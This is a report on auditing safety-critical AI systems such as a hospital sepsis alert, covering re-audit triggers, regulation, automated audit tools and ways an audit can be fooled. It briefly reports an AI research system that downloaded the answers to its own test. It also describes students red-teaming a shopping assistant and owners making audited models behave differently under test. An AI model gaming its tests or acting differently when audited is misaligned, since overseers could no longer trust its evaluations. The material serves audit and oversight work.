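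Staff can sometimes keep a model running after a finding lapses. Switching off the example alert would deprive patients of a warning that may still work well. The hospital could keep it on, set a deadline for new tests and have nurses make extra checks until then. For a driverless car, it is usually safer to withdraw it from the affected conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

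The hardest question is how large a change has to be to trigger an extra audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on what should trigger re-certification of an AI system. A limit on each single change can also miss small losses that add up. If ten updates each lower sensitivity by half a percentage point, no single update looks serious, but sensitivity falls by 5 points in total. The auditors should compare every new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed a full audit.

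### Events that should bring the next audit forward

Safety rules in most industries already require manufacturers to test and re-certify a system after they change it. The National Academies committee expects these rules to need extending for learned components, to cover model updates and changes in the conditions of use. For the example alert, the list of triggers could be:

| Event | Findings in doubt | What the extra audit does |
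|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model or changes the threshold | Sensitivity, false alarms, gaps between groups | Runs the old and new versions on the same stored patients before release |
| The laboratory or a ward gets a new sensor | Sensitivity, the reference data for drift tests | Measures the same patients with both sensors and compares the scores |
| Another ward or hospital starts using the alert | Suitability in the new place | Runs a silent test there |
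| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Any finding that the incident contradicts | Reconstructs the case from the log and looks for similar ones |
| A drift alarm persists | Unknown until someone finds the cause | Confirms the diagnoses of a fresh sample of patients |
| The supplier is sold, ends support or replaces a component or data source | Maintenance, and possibly performance | Checks who holds the code and data and who can retrain the model |

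A retrained version is the easiest case, because the auditors don't have to wait for new patients. Suppose they run both versions on the stored readings of 1,000 septic patients. The new version flags 40 patients that the old one missed, and misses 20 that the old one flagged, so its sensitivity is 2 points higher. If b and c are the numbers of patients that only one version flagged, and n is the number of patients, the standard error of the difference is about:

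√(b + c)/n = √60/1,000 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The improvement is 2.6 standard errors, more than chance would normally explain. If the auditors had tested each version on a different 1,000 patients, the standard error would have been 1.8 points and the result would have been inconclusive. Clinicians should also read the notes of the 20 patients whom only the old version flagged, since those patients may have something in common. The comparison is fair only if none of the 1,000 patients were in the new training data.

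Incidents that trigger an extra audit need to be defined more carefully. Even at its required sensitivity, the example alert misses about four septic patients a week, so a single missed patient cannot be a trigger. Better triggers are a death after an alarm that nobody received, a failure that the auditors had not thought of, or the return of a fault that the supplier had reported as fixed. The last of these happened when Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones after a recall meant to stop them from doing so.

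Too many triggers would exhaust the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting to changes. A graded response avoids most of the unnecessary work. Within a few days, one person checks which findings depend on the changed condition. The auditors then repeat only those tests, and start a full audit if the results are bad or if several findings have lapsed at once.

### What the law requires

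Current law leaves much of the decision about when to audit to suppliers and their customers. Most of the rules below rely on examining a quality management system, a manufacturer's procedures for designing, testing and maintaining its products. In the EU, the examiner is often a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

| Rules | Who examines | How often | What they examine | Status in December 2026 |
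|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI in medical devices | Notified body | "Periodic", with no stated interval | Management system; tests of the model are optional | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most separately listed high-risk uses | The supplier itself | No outside audits | Management system and technical documents | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU medical device law | Notified body | At least yearly, and unannounced at least every five years | Mainly the management system, with samples of documents and devices | In force |
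| US change control plans for medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan; the manufacturer tests each change | Before authorisation, then at each planned change | The model | In force |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval authority | Before approval, followed by reports from use | Management system, safety case and driving tests | Not yet in force |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to audit AI periodically. *Annex VII* of the Act requires notified bodies to carry out "periodic audits" to make sure that the supplier maintains and applies its management system. They may also test the AI system during these audits, but they don't have to. Their powers are stronger when they first assess a system. They can then inspect the training and test data, run their own tests if the supplier's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, examine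 the model's parameters. A supplier could therefore pass every later audit without anyone outside the company testing its model again.

Many safety-critical systems will not get even these audits. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, suppliers of systems for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III assess themselves. The list includes AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water and electricity.

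The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation also moved machinery into the group of products, which already included cars and aircraft, that follow their own industry's rules instead of the Act's audit procedure. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements.

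An exemption for older systems works against periodic auditing. If the example alert is on the market before August 2028, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving its model unchanged, which would also leave the model most exposed to drift.

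EU medical device law already applies to a sepsis alert and would normally place it in a risk class that requires a notified body. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires surveillance audits at least every 12 months and unannounced audits, which include tests on a sample of devices, at least every five years. The sample tests were designed for factory products such as pacemakers, where one unit may differ from the next. All copies of a program are identical, and checking that a copy matches its documents doesn't show that it still works on current patients. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules, so these intervals could change.

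Certificates under that law last at most five years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) instructs notified bodies to renew them without repeating the first assessment, and to concentrate on evidence from use, changes to the device and updates to the risk analysis. When a manufacturer plans a change to an approved device, the notified body has at most 30 days to review it, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to update the certificate. These limits add up to 140 days, not counting pauses while the manufacturer answers questions, so a supplier that retrained its model every quarter could have the next version ready before the notified body had approved the last one.

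Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid such delays by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the example alert, a plan could allow retraining every six months on the same inputs if each new version flags at least 80% of septic patients in both groups. That plan would not cover a version for children. The AI Act contains a similar exception. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the supplier determined and documented the change in advance.

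Such plans include tests of the model itself, which most periodic audits are not required to include. Their weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests. FDA inspectors schedule visits to manufacturers according to risk, and they check the quality system more than the accuracy of any one model. A hospital could reasonably ask the manufacturer for the test results for each new version and repeat the tests on its own patients.

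The UN has drafted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show, in a safety case, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority reviews the case and audits the manufacturer's analysis of traffic scenarios. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and real driving. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its cars and reports significant safety events. Inside Global Tech's outline mentions no fixed interval for later audits. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an official explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

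A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so the binding version cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United States and China take part through a parallel set of rules, which binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. The EU has had its own regulation since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines an assessment of the car's safety concept with tests and an audit of the manufacturer's management system.

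Under all these rules, the outside examiner checks the manufacturer. If the example hospital bought a new blood analyser in February, no notified body or agency would come to retest the alert. The hospital would have to list a new analyser as a trigger in its own audit plan and require the supplier, by contract, to help with the tests.

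## Automated audit tools and the work they do

An audit plan with so many triggers is practical only if software does most of the repetitive work. Some of that work would take people too long. For example, a person who looks at each of a million driving images for ten seconds needs about 2,800 hours, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Having a second person check every image doubles the hours.

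The number of combinations of conditions grows even faster. If weather, light, road surface and seven other conditions can each take four values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Running them all nonstop at one test a minute would take about two years.

Groups of patients multiply in the same way. With six attributes such as age band, ward and time of day, each with four values, the number of subgroups defined by up to three attributes is:

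(6 × 4) + (15 × 4²) + (20 × 4³) = 24 + 240 + 1,280 = 1,544

An analyst who spent five minutes on each subgroup would need 129 hours, and would have to repeat the work for the next version of the model. A computer can compare them all in seconds, but the number of patients stays the same. The average subgroup defined by three attributes contains only about 16 of the example alert's 1,000 septic patients a year, so a fast search produces many suspected problems that people then have to check.

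### Validating the data

The yearly audit of the example alert could begin overnight with a program that reads every record the audit uses. It checks that each value lies in a possible range, that the files match their signatures, that no patient appears in both the training and the test data, and that the hospital stored every input before the prediction. It also runs the search for suspicious labels. By morning it has listed 310 temperatures above 90 °C, all from one ward, and 250 patients whose labels look wrong.

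The auditors have to interpret the list. The temperatures are probably in Fahrenheit, but someone must find out whether the mistake is only in the export for the audit or also in the data sent to the live alert, which would be a safety incident. Clinicians have to read the 250 patients' notes.

Nirujan and colleagues describe two more specialised data tools. AIDRIN scores a dataset for unbalanced classes and for the risk that someone could identify the people in it. E-FAIR-DB searches tables for rules that link an attribute such as gender to an outcome such as income. In the alert's data, a rule like "patients on ward 9 never have sepsis" would probably point to missing diagnoses.

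### Searching for weak subgroups

The program next looks for patients whom the alert serves badly. Many subgroup tools leave it to the analyst to define each group, as *Divisi* (2025) notes, while others search for the groups themselves. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes an early search program called Slice Finder. Applied to the alert, it would work like this:

1. The program divides numerical attributes into bands, such as the age of the last lactate result.
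2. It compares the miss rate in each subgroup defined by one attribute with the miss rate among all other patients.
3. It sets aside the subgroups that are clearly worse and splits the others by one more attribute.
4. It repeats this, level by level, until it has found as many weak subgroups as the auditors asked for. Large groups with simple definitions come first.

Suppose the alert misses 200 of the 1,000 septic patients, and the program reports:

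| Subgroup | Septic patients | Missed | Miss rate | Miss rate among all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical wards | 200 | 48 | 24% | 19% |
| Lactate result over 12 hours old | 250 | 60 | 24% | 19% |
| Both | 50 | 25 | 50% | 18% |

The first two differences are each under 2 standard errors, so chance could explain them. The third is 4.4 standard errors, above the threshold of about 4.2 set by a Bonferroni correction for 1,544 comparisons. An analyst who checked wards and laboratory delays separately would have found no significant difference.

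With dozens of attributes, there are too many subgroups to check one by one, so audit programs use shortcuts. One is a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the patients into separate branches. This is quick, but when two weak subgroups overlap, a tree finds at most one of them. Another uses the fact that a subgroup cannot contain more patients than the group it belongs to. If the auditors want at least 30 septic patients in every subgroup, and only 25 share a particular ward and age band, the program can skip all 16 three-attribute subgroups inside that pair. SliceLine, a program covered in *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), uses rules of this kind to find the worst subgroups exactly without examining every one.

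A person decides which attributes the search may use, how small a group still matters, and whether a finding makes medical sense. The combination in the table makes medical sense because the alert is known to depend on recent lactate results, but the auditors would still confirm the finding on new patients.

### Searching images that nobody has described

X-rays and street scenes often come with few recorded attributes that an audit can use to search for errors. In a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites that review and tests a way to audit a model without such records. The researchers used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to recognise enlarged hearts. A second,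 general-purpose image model then turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program grouped X-rays that looked alike and had received similar scores from the first model, and the researchers measured the errors in each cluster.

The search produced 15 groups. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across them, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age and race. The range is wider partly because the clustering uses the model's own scores. This puts high-scoring X-rays together in groups that will have high sensitivity and many false alarms. In the most extreme group, the model flagged 98% of the patients with enlarged hearts and 98% of those without. Only that group differed significantly from the rest in AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

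Auditors also need to name the clusters carefully. In one cluster, where heavy men were over-represented, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients for manual assessment. But among all patients with a body mass index above 40, the model detected 47%, the same as for patients in general. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered cluster often does no worse than usual on the full group that the cluster seems to represent. It draws on *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), in which people formed and checked hypotheses about where a model does badly. Auditors should therefore measure the model's performance on the whole group before naming a cluster after it.

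Some clusters are hard to explain. Sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters with support devices such as tubes, and the researchers couldn't find the reason even in unusually detailed records. In another cluster where the model performed poorly, they saw many pacemakers in the images. An expert has to decide how to respond to such a finding. A medically relevant trait may call for recalibrating the model, a distorted image may call for another X-ray, and a misleading clue such as a pacemaker may call for retraining. When the researchers retrained their model with the pacemaker cluster marked, its balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and its accuracy on healthy patients) on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

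### Generating tests

The program also automates the stress tests by altering several conditions in a real record at once. Ten conditions with four values each have too many combinations to test them all, but there are only 720 pairs of values (45 pairs of conditions × 16 pairs of values for each), and each test covers 45 of them. The program uses pairwise test design, which means it searches for a short list of tests that includes every pair at least once.

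Three conditions with two values each show the idea. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover all twelve pairs:

| Test | Lactate result | Ward | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recent | Medical | Under 65 |
| 2 | Recent | Surgical | 65 or over |
| 3 | Missing | Medical | 65 or over |
| 4 | Missing | Surgical | Under 65 |

For longer lists, a simple method is to choose each new test to cover as many missing pairs as possible. Ten conditions with four values each give 720 pairs of values to cover. A random test covers any given pair with probability 1/16, so the best available test always covers at least a sixteenth of the pairs still missing. After n tests, at most 720 × (15/16)ⁿ pairs remain. This falls below 1 at n = 102, so 102 tests are enough. In practice, programs that use this method usually need only about 30.

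As with the road signs, testing pairs can miss a fault that needs three conditions. For example, the four tests above never include an older surgical patient without a lactate result. Covering every combination of three values among ten conditions takes at least 64 tests. Software that alters records can easily run that many, but it is a lot to run with a car on a test track.

Invented patients have no diagnosis, so there is no correct answer to compare with the alert's score. A clinician has to write rules for how the score may change, for example that it must not fall by more than 0.05 when the lactate result goes missing. The clinician also removes impossible combinations, such as a child on the geriatric ward. These tests check for erratic behaviour and do not estimate sensitivity.

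### Drift checks, release rules and the report

The program then compares this year's inputs with the reference data. In the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, drift checks often run separately from the model so that they do not delay its predictions. One cybersecurity system reported drift within 18 seconds, while each prediction took about 50 milliseconds. A hospital hardly needs that speed, but it does need to know what caused the drift. Some newer tools trace a shift back through a causal map, a diagram of what influences what. In its alert, the program might report that lactate values rose on 12 February and list the analyser, the export software and the mix of patients as possible sources. Someone then telephones the laboratory. Without possible causes to check, teams that receive many alarms may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

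If the supplier has a new version ready, release checks written as code decide whether it can go live. The auditors and the hospital write each requirement as a rule that a computer can evaluate, and the release software applies the rules whenever someone submits a new version. In the stricter designs, missing evidence counts as a failure. For version 2.4 of the alert, tested on 1,000 septic patients, the result could be:

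| Rule | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model file matches the version tested | Signatures agree | Pass |
| No test patient appears in the training data | No matches | Pass |
| The lower 95% limit for sensitivity is at least 80% | 830 of 1,000 flagged, lower limit 80.7% | Pass |
| The same limit holds in group B | 83 of 100 flagged, lower limit 75.6% | Fail |
| A named clinician has reviewed the missed cases | No entry | Fail |

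The software blocks the release. The second failure is easy to fix, but the hospital must decide what to do about the first. The alert flagged 83% of septic patients in both groups, and group B failed only because it is small. With 100 patients, the alert would have to flag 87 of them to pass. The hospital could add last year's group B patients to the test, or allow the new version with extra manual checks for group B. It could also lower the limit, and the rule's history would then show who made the change and when, which is an advantage over a judgement made in a meeting.

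Nirujan and colleagues found that many of these systems still depend on someone turning a broad principle, such as fairness, into a rule by hand. People write these rules differently, and the rules go out of date when the law or the model changes. The software also enforces limits strictly even when they are badly chosen.

At the end, the program drafts a report in which every figure links to the records behind it. People must still decide how serious each finding is, whether the wards can keep using the alert, and who must fix each problem and by when.

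### What the tools left out

Few auditors have a chain of tools as complete as this. Poland (2022), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, described free programs that mostly measure fairness or explain a model's outputs. One of them, IBM's AI Fairness 360, offers more than 70 measures of fairness. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked much more widely. They began searching in August 2022, updated their list until September 2023 and collected 390 tools. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Some of the tools serve more than one purpose:

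| Work that the tools support | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring or explaining a model's performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms and choosing what to audit | 43 |
| Collecting data without the owner's help | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Giving auditors controlled access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

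The largest category offers less than its size suggests, because 75 of its 184 tools are statements of principles or similar documents, and only 8% of the category includes any code or data. Ojewale and colleagues found almost no tools to help auditors explain their results, and no public register of audit reports. They also found no tool for cleaning and organising audit data, although several practitioners wanted one. A government auditor told them that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", what their columns are and how to join them.

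Practitioners also doubted some of the tools they had. Nearly a third of the performance tools were proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect their methods. SHAP, the most popular performance tool on GitHub, estimates how much each input contributed to a score, and critics argue that its results are easy to misuse. One auditor pointed out that when software alters inputs, it may produce combinations no real person has. This is why a clinician strikes out impossible test cases for the alert.

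The researchers found interviewees largely through their own contacts and searched in English, so the survey describes North American and European auditing best. It is also three years old, and some of the gaps have narrowed. Most of the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed appeared after 2023, and they cover release checks, tools that test whether data are ready for training, and records that link each model to the exact data and code used to build it. Language models can now draft audit reports and sort findings for the people who must act on them.

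Audit tools are adopted more slowly than they are invented. One of the reviewed studies examined 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers had adopted simple programs for recording experiments far more often than drift monitoring or validation after deployment. The simple programs are useful immediately, whereas monitoring and validation require developers to rebuild part of their system. Nirujan and colleagues also found that human oversight received relatively little attention, and that few studies determined who should be responsible for acting on a warning.

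### Auditing agents that find failures

An auditing agent is an AI system that carries out part of an audit, such as devising tests or judging outputs. The programs above follow fixed rules, while an agent can propose a test that nobody specified. This makes the agent more useful for discovering unexpected harms, but it also makes its judgements harder to trust.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They asked 71 students at a US university to get a shopping assistant to fail, for example to recommend something dangerous or invent a product's features. Most of the students had never done such work. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three agents, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested messages to send, another read the conversation and pointed out possible failures, and the third drafted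 the report.

With the agents, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them. The students also tried more kinds of attack, an average of 3.3 each instead of 2.5. But the agents did not add any kind that the group had missed, because the students had collectively tried every kind on the researchers' list without help.

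Some of the increase may come from a change in how the students judged attacks. The students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they first saw an agent's assessment. That agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, while the students counted only 51 as successful attacks, and some students complained that it reported too much. Even so, their label for the type of failure matched the agent's in 96% of the exchanges it had flagged. They rated 43% of the assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. Separating better attacks from more lenient judging would require experts to rate the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents, as Park and colleagues recommend for future studies.

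The reports give clearer evidence of reliance. Assisted reports were about three times as long as unassisted ones, but the students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the assisted reports. In a safety audit, a clinician's signature on such a report would suggest a review that had hardly taken place.

The agent that suggested messages left more of the thinking to the students, who had to choose what to send and how to continue, but six still said that their own ideas had begun to follow its examples. For the example alert, it would be sensible for clinicians to write down their own worries and judge a set of missed cases before seeing the agent's suggestions and verdicts.

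### Auditing agents that check the test itself

A second use of agents is to check benchmarks for faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that does this for benchmarks that test AI agents. Each task in such a benchmark has an instruction, a reference solution, a program that marks the answers and a computing environment. BenchGuard gives all four to a language model and asks it to look for contradictions. In one task, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read another. In a second, the instruction required chemical formulas but the marking program checked for drug names, so a correct answer would fail.

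Both faults were in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. BenchGuard found 12 faults there, and the benchmark's developers confirmed them all. This proves that the method finds real faults, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many others remain.

Tu and colleagues used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark. Experts working independently had already revised 17 of them, and Tu's team divided those corrections into 24 separate issues.

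| | Issues found, of 24 | Findings reported | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 13 (54.2%) | 66 | $5.98 |
| Five models together | 20 (83.3%) | 383 | $14.38 |

The combination did much better than any single model because the five models found different issues. The whole audit took less than 12 minutes. People still need to review the results, because along with the extra detections, the combined list had nearly eight findings per task, many of them duplicates.

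It is uncertain how many of those findings were false. On the tasks that the experts had revised, 23% to 47% of findings matched an expert's correction exactly, depending on the model, and 56% to 83% matched at least partly. Some of the rest were real faults that the experts had missed. In one task, all five models noticed that the reference solution silently removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned. The researchers sorted the 272 findings that matched no correction and judged 24 of them, covering five distinct problems, to be strong candidates for real faults. The sorting took under an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding, which is enough time to group findings but not to investigate each one. The percentages therefore measure agreement with experts, not the rate of false findings.

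The method would suit the example alert's paperwork. An agent could compare the definitions of sepsis in the contract, the test report and the code that calculates sensitivity. A reviewer who reads one document at a time can easily miss a mismatch, which could invalidate a result that looks flawless.

These studies don't show that an agent can audit a safety-critical model. Park and colleagues attacked a shopping assistant, and Tu and colleagues examined benchmarks. Bissoto and colleagues tested a medical model, but with a clustering program that makes no judgements of its own. An agent that is good at provoking a chatbot with words may not help find out why an alert misses surgical patients. Until someone has tested agents on medical alerts or braking systems with known faults, hospitals and car makers should use them to suggest leads, not to clear a model for use.

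### Whether tools narrow an audit

Critics of automated auditing worry that people will audit whatever the tools can measure. The survey by Ojewale and colleagues offers some support for this concern. They found only two tools specifically for qualitative analysis, and practitioners complained that checklists and software focused on fairness and neglected privacy, safety and whether a product worked at all. The researchers also warn of "audit washing", in which an organisation uses an audit to make a bad practice look respectable. For instance, a program can measure the accuracy of software that supposedly predicts criminality from faces without anyone asking whether such software should exist.

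Hospitals face this danger too. The algorithm that ranked patients by the cost of their care would have passed an automated accuracy test, and no subgroup search using cost as the label would have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict. None of the programs described here would detect that nurses on one ward had turned down the alarm volume, either.

Without tools, auditors with limited time check only the few groups they happen to think of, and they would rarely think of surgical patients with old lactate results. Tools let auditors measure more things, but auditors still have to decide what is worth measuring. The harm comes when they accept a finished report full of figures in place of making that decision.

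Auditors can prevent much of this by settling the scope, the possible harms and the meaning of the label before they run any software. They should also reserve time to watch the alert in use and talk to staff. Their report should list the questions that no measurement could answer, so that a long table of passes does not hide them.

### Testing a tool with planted faults

A tool that reports no problems may have found a sound model, or it may not work. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, observe that people rarely stress-test the parts of an audit pipeline, so it is unclear which results to trust. They built a pipeline for clinical risk models and pushed each of its five stages until it failed, using artificial data for 16 disease tasks in which they knew the right answers. Auditors can do something similar by planting faults in a copy of the hospital's own data:

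| Tool | Planted fault | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|
| Label check | Reverse 100 labels that clinicians have confirmed | The patient is on the list of suspects |
| Subgroup search | Delete half the correct alarms for one combination of ward and age | The tool reports that group or a close match |
| Drift check | Raise lactate values by 10% from a chosen date | An alarm, with roughly the right date |
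| Release rules | Replace the model file or remove a test report | The software blocks the release |
| Auditing agent | Change figures in the supplier's report | The agent names the figure and the evidence against it |

The people who run the tool should not know what the planted faults are or how many there are. They should also run it on an unaltered copy, because a tool that flags everything would find every planted fault. The auditors should vary the size of the faults to find the smallest gap that the tool detects. Halving the alarms in a subgroup is easy to notice, so they might also remove only a fifth or a tenth of them. Nirujan and colleagues describe a program called Augur that applies this method to drift. It adds artificial drift of known size while the developers are still building the model, and shows which drift measures react when performance falls. Different measures suited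 different kinds of change, so a hospital should run such a trial to choose its measure.

The number of planted faults limits how precisely the trial can measure a tool's detection rate. If a tool finds 27 of 30 faults, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 97%.

To test their clustering, Bissoto and colleagues drew bright vertical lines and hospital tags on X-rays, mostly those of patients with enlarged hearts, so that a newly trained model would learn to rely on the marks. The clustering then separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about the marks. An analyst who knew about only one of the marks would have missed the largest gaps. The marks were designed to have a strong effect, so the trial shows that the method finds gross faults but provides little evidence about subtle ones.

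*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough trial of an auditing agent, which concerned scientific research. The researchers took 50 claims from a report by an AI research system and altered 25 to make the results look better. An agent with access to the system's complete, organised records scored 0.965 on F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of flags that were right. With the report alone it scored 0.268, much worse than the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every claim. When the researchers gave the agent the less orderly records of two other systems, it missed errors because the evidence was scattered across notebooks and logs. An auditing agent for the example alert would depend just as heavily on the hospital's records.

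The same team gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. The four who had an agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The sample is very small, but the gap is large. The agent also discovered that the research system had downloaded the answers to its own test, an error nobody had planted.

Planted faults are usually far more common in a trial than real faults are in practice, so a larger share of the tool's flags will be right in the trial than in practice. Suppose an agent catches 96% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. If half the claims are wrong, as in the trial above, 97% of its flags are right. If only 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, it raises about 19 correct flags and 29 false ones, so only 40% are right. Auditors should recalculate this share for the number of faults they expect,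 as they would for the alert's own alarms.

Artificial faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as Penquitt and colleagues found with label errors in driving images. A good trial therefore includes real faults from the hospital's own history, such as a batch of wrongly coded diagnoses or a laboratory fault, restored in a copy of the data.

The trial has to be repeated whenever the tool changes, and tools built on language models change often. Four practitioners who tried Park and colleagues' system wanted to know how current its attacks were and to rerun a successful attack after a repair. If an auditing agent found ten failures last year and two this year, the alert may have improved, or the agent may have got worse. Running this year's agent on last year's version of the alert would help to show which.

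## What can make an audit's result untrustworthy

Auditors can check that an audit tool works by planting faults for it to find, but this does not confirm that the supplier gave them the same model the hospital uses. Even an audit with sound methods can mislead a hospital if the model behaves differently during the test than in normal use, if the auditors depend on the supplier, or if nobody has to act on their findings. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from hiring tools and general-purpose language models, and some of it applies only loosely to sepsis alerts or automatic emergency braking.

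### When the audited system is not the one in use

The best-known case is Volkswagen's. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

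The laboratory measurements were correct, and repeating the test would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure for new cars.

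The tested system can differ from the live one by accident. The supplier of the example alert might send the auditors last month's version, or the hospital might have changed the threshold since. Auditors can check by rerunning the audited version on inputs from the hospital's own log and comparing the scores with those logged. If the live alert gave a different score for 5% of patients, a random sample of 60 log entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The log has to come from the hospital because a supplier that wanted to mislead the auditors could edit its own.

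Auditors who can only send queries have a much weaker defence. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out how much such an audit can prove against a dishonest owner. They describe the audit as a game:

1. The owner tells the auditors what kind of model it uses, such as decision trees.
2. The auditors send a set of inputs, S, and record the answers of the model h.
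3. The owner may then replace h with any other model h′ of the same kind, provided that h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S. The auditors could expose any other replacement by repeating their queries.

The audit protects people only if every model that fits the recorded answers has a similar gap between groups. Earlier research suggested that auditors could ensure this with fewer queries by choosing them cleverly. Godinot and colleagues proved that if the type of model the owner uses can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries does better than picking them at random, because the auditor can't use the answer for one patient to predict the answer for another.

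Even a large test leaves the owner free to change much of the model's behavior. Suppose the auditors query 1,000 of the example hospital's 18,000 patients in group A and 1,000 of the 2,000 in group B. The owner can still choose the model's answers for everyone else. If the auditors query s of a group's N patients, the share of that group that the model flags can still vary by 1 − s/N, which is 94 percentage points for group A and 50 for group B. For a given group, this range depends only on how many patients the auditors query, not on which ones.

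This is a worst case, since an alert that gave arbitrary answers would be useless to doctors. But the proof also covers models that can fit any set of answers with a limited number of errors. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments on common kinds of model, the more flexible ones, which can fit almost any data, were particularly hard to audit robustly. A short scoring rule gives its owner far less room to manipulate the audit. The results concern yes/no decisions and gaps between two groups, so they apply fairly directly to a sepsis alert, but less so to a car's planning software. A signed copy of the model removes the problem, because the owner can no longer replace the model unnoticed.

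An owner could also give auditors and ordinary users different answers at the same time. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) examines whether auditors can detect this from what they already know about the task. An owner who knows what the auditors expect, for example because they use a public dataset, can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Auditors are more likely to detect the deception if they use their own labelled cases that the owner has never seen, because answers altered to look fair often won't match the labels.

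Suppose a supplier wants to hide a 10-point gap in the share of patients flagged, and the test includes 1,000 patients from group B. The supplier has to change the model's answers for 100 of them. If 70 of those answers were right and 30 were wrong, the changes add 40 errors and lower accuracy for group B by 4 points. Whether the auditors notice depends on the error rate at which they become suspicious. If the limit is strict, they may accuse an honest supplier whose model is mediocre, while a loose limit leaves room to hide a gap. The theory assumes that an honest model always stays within the limit, which auditors cannot guarantee in practice.

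The example hospital is in a good position to use this method because its clinicians can confirm the diagnoses of patients whose records the supplier has never had. The auditors can also make their queries look like normal use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumed that the owner could recognise the audit queries, but an owner that cannot recognise them cannot treat them differently.

Evidence from a model's owner can be inconsistent, as in two cases involving Meta. Scientists found errors in data that the company had shared with them, and critics later found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects. Neither case proves an intention to deceive, but both are reasons to check an owner's data against an independent source.

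### When a model responds to who is asking

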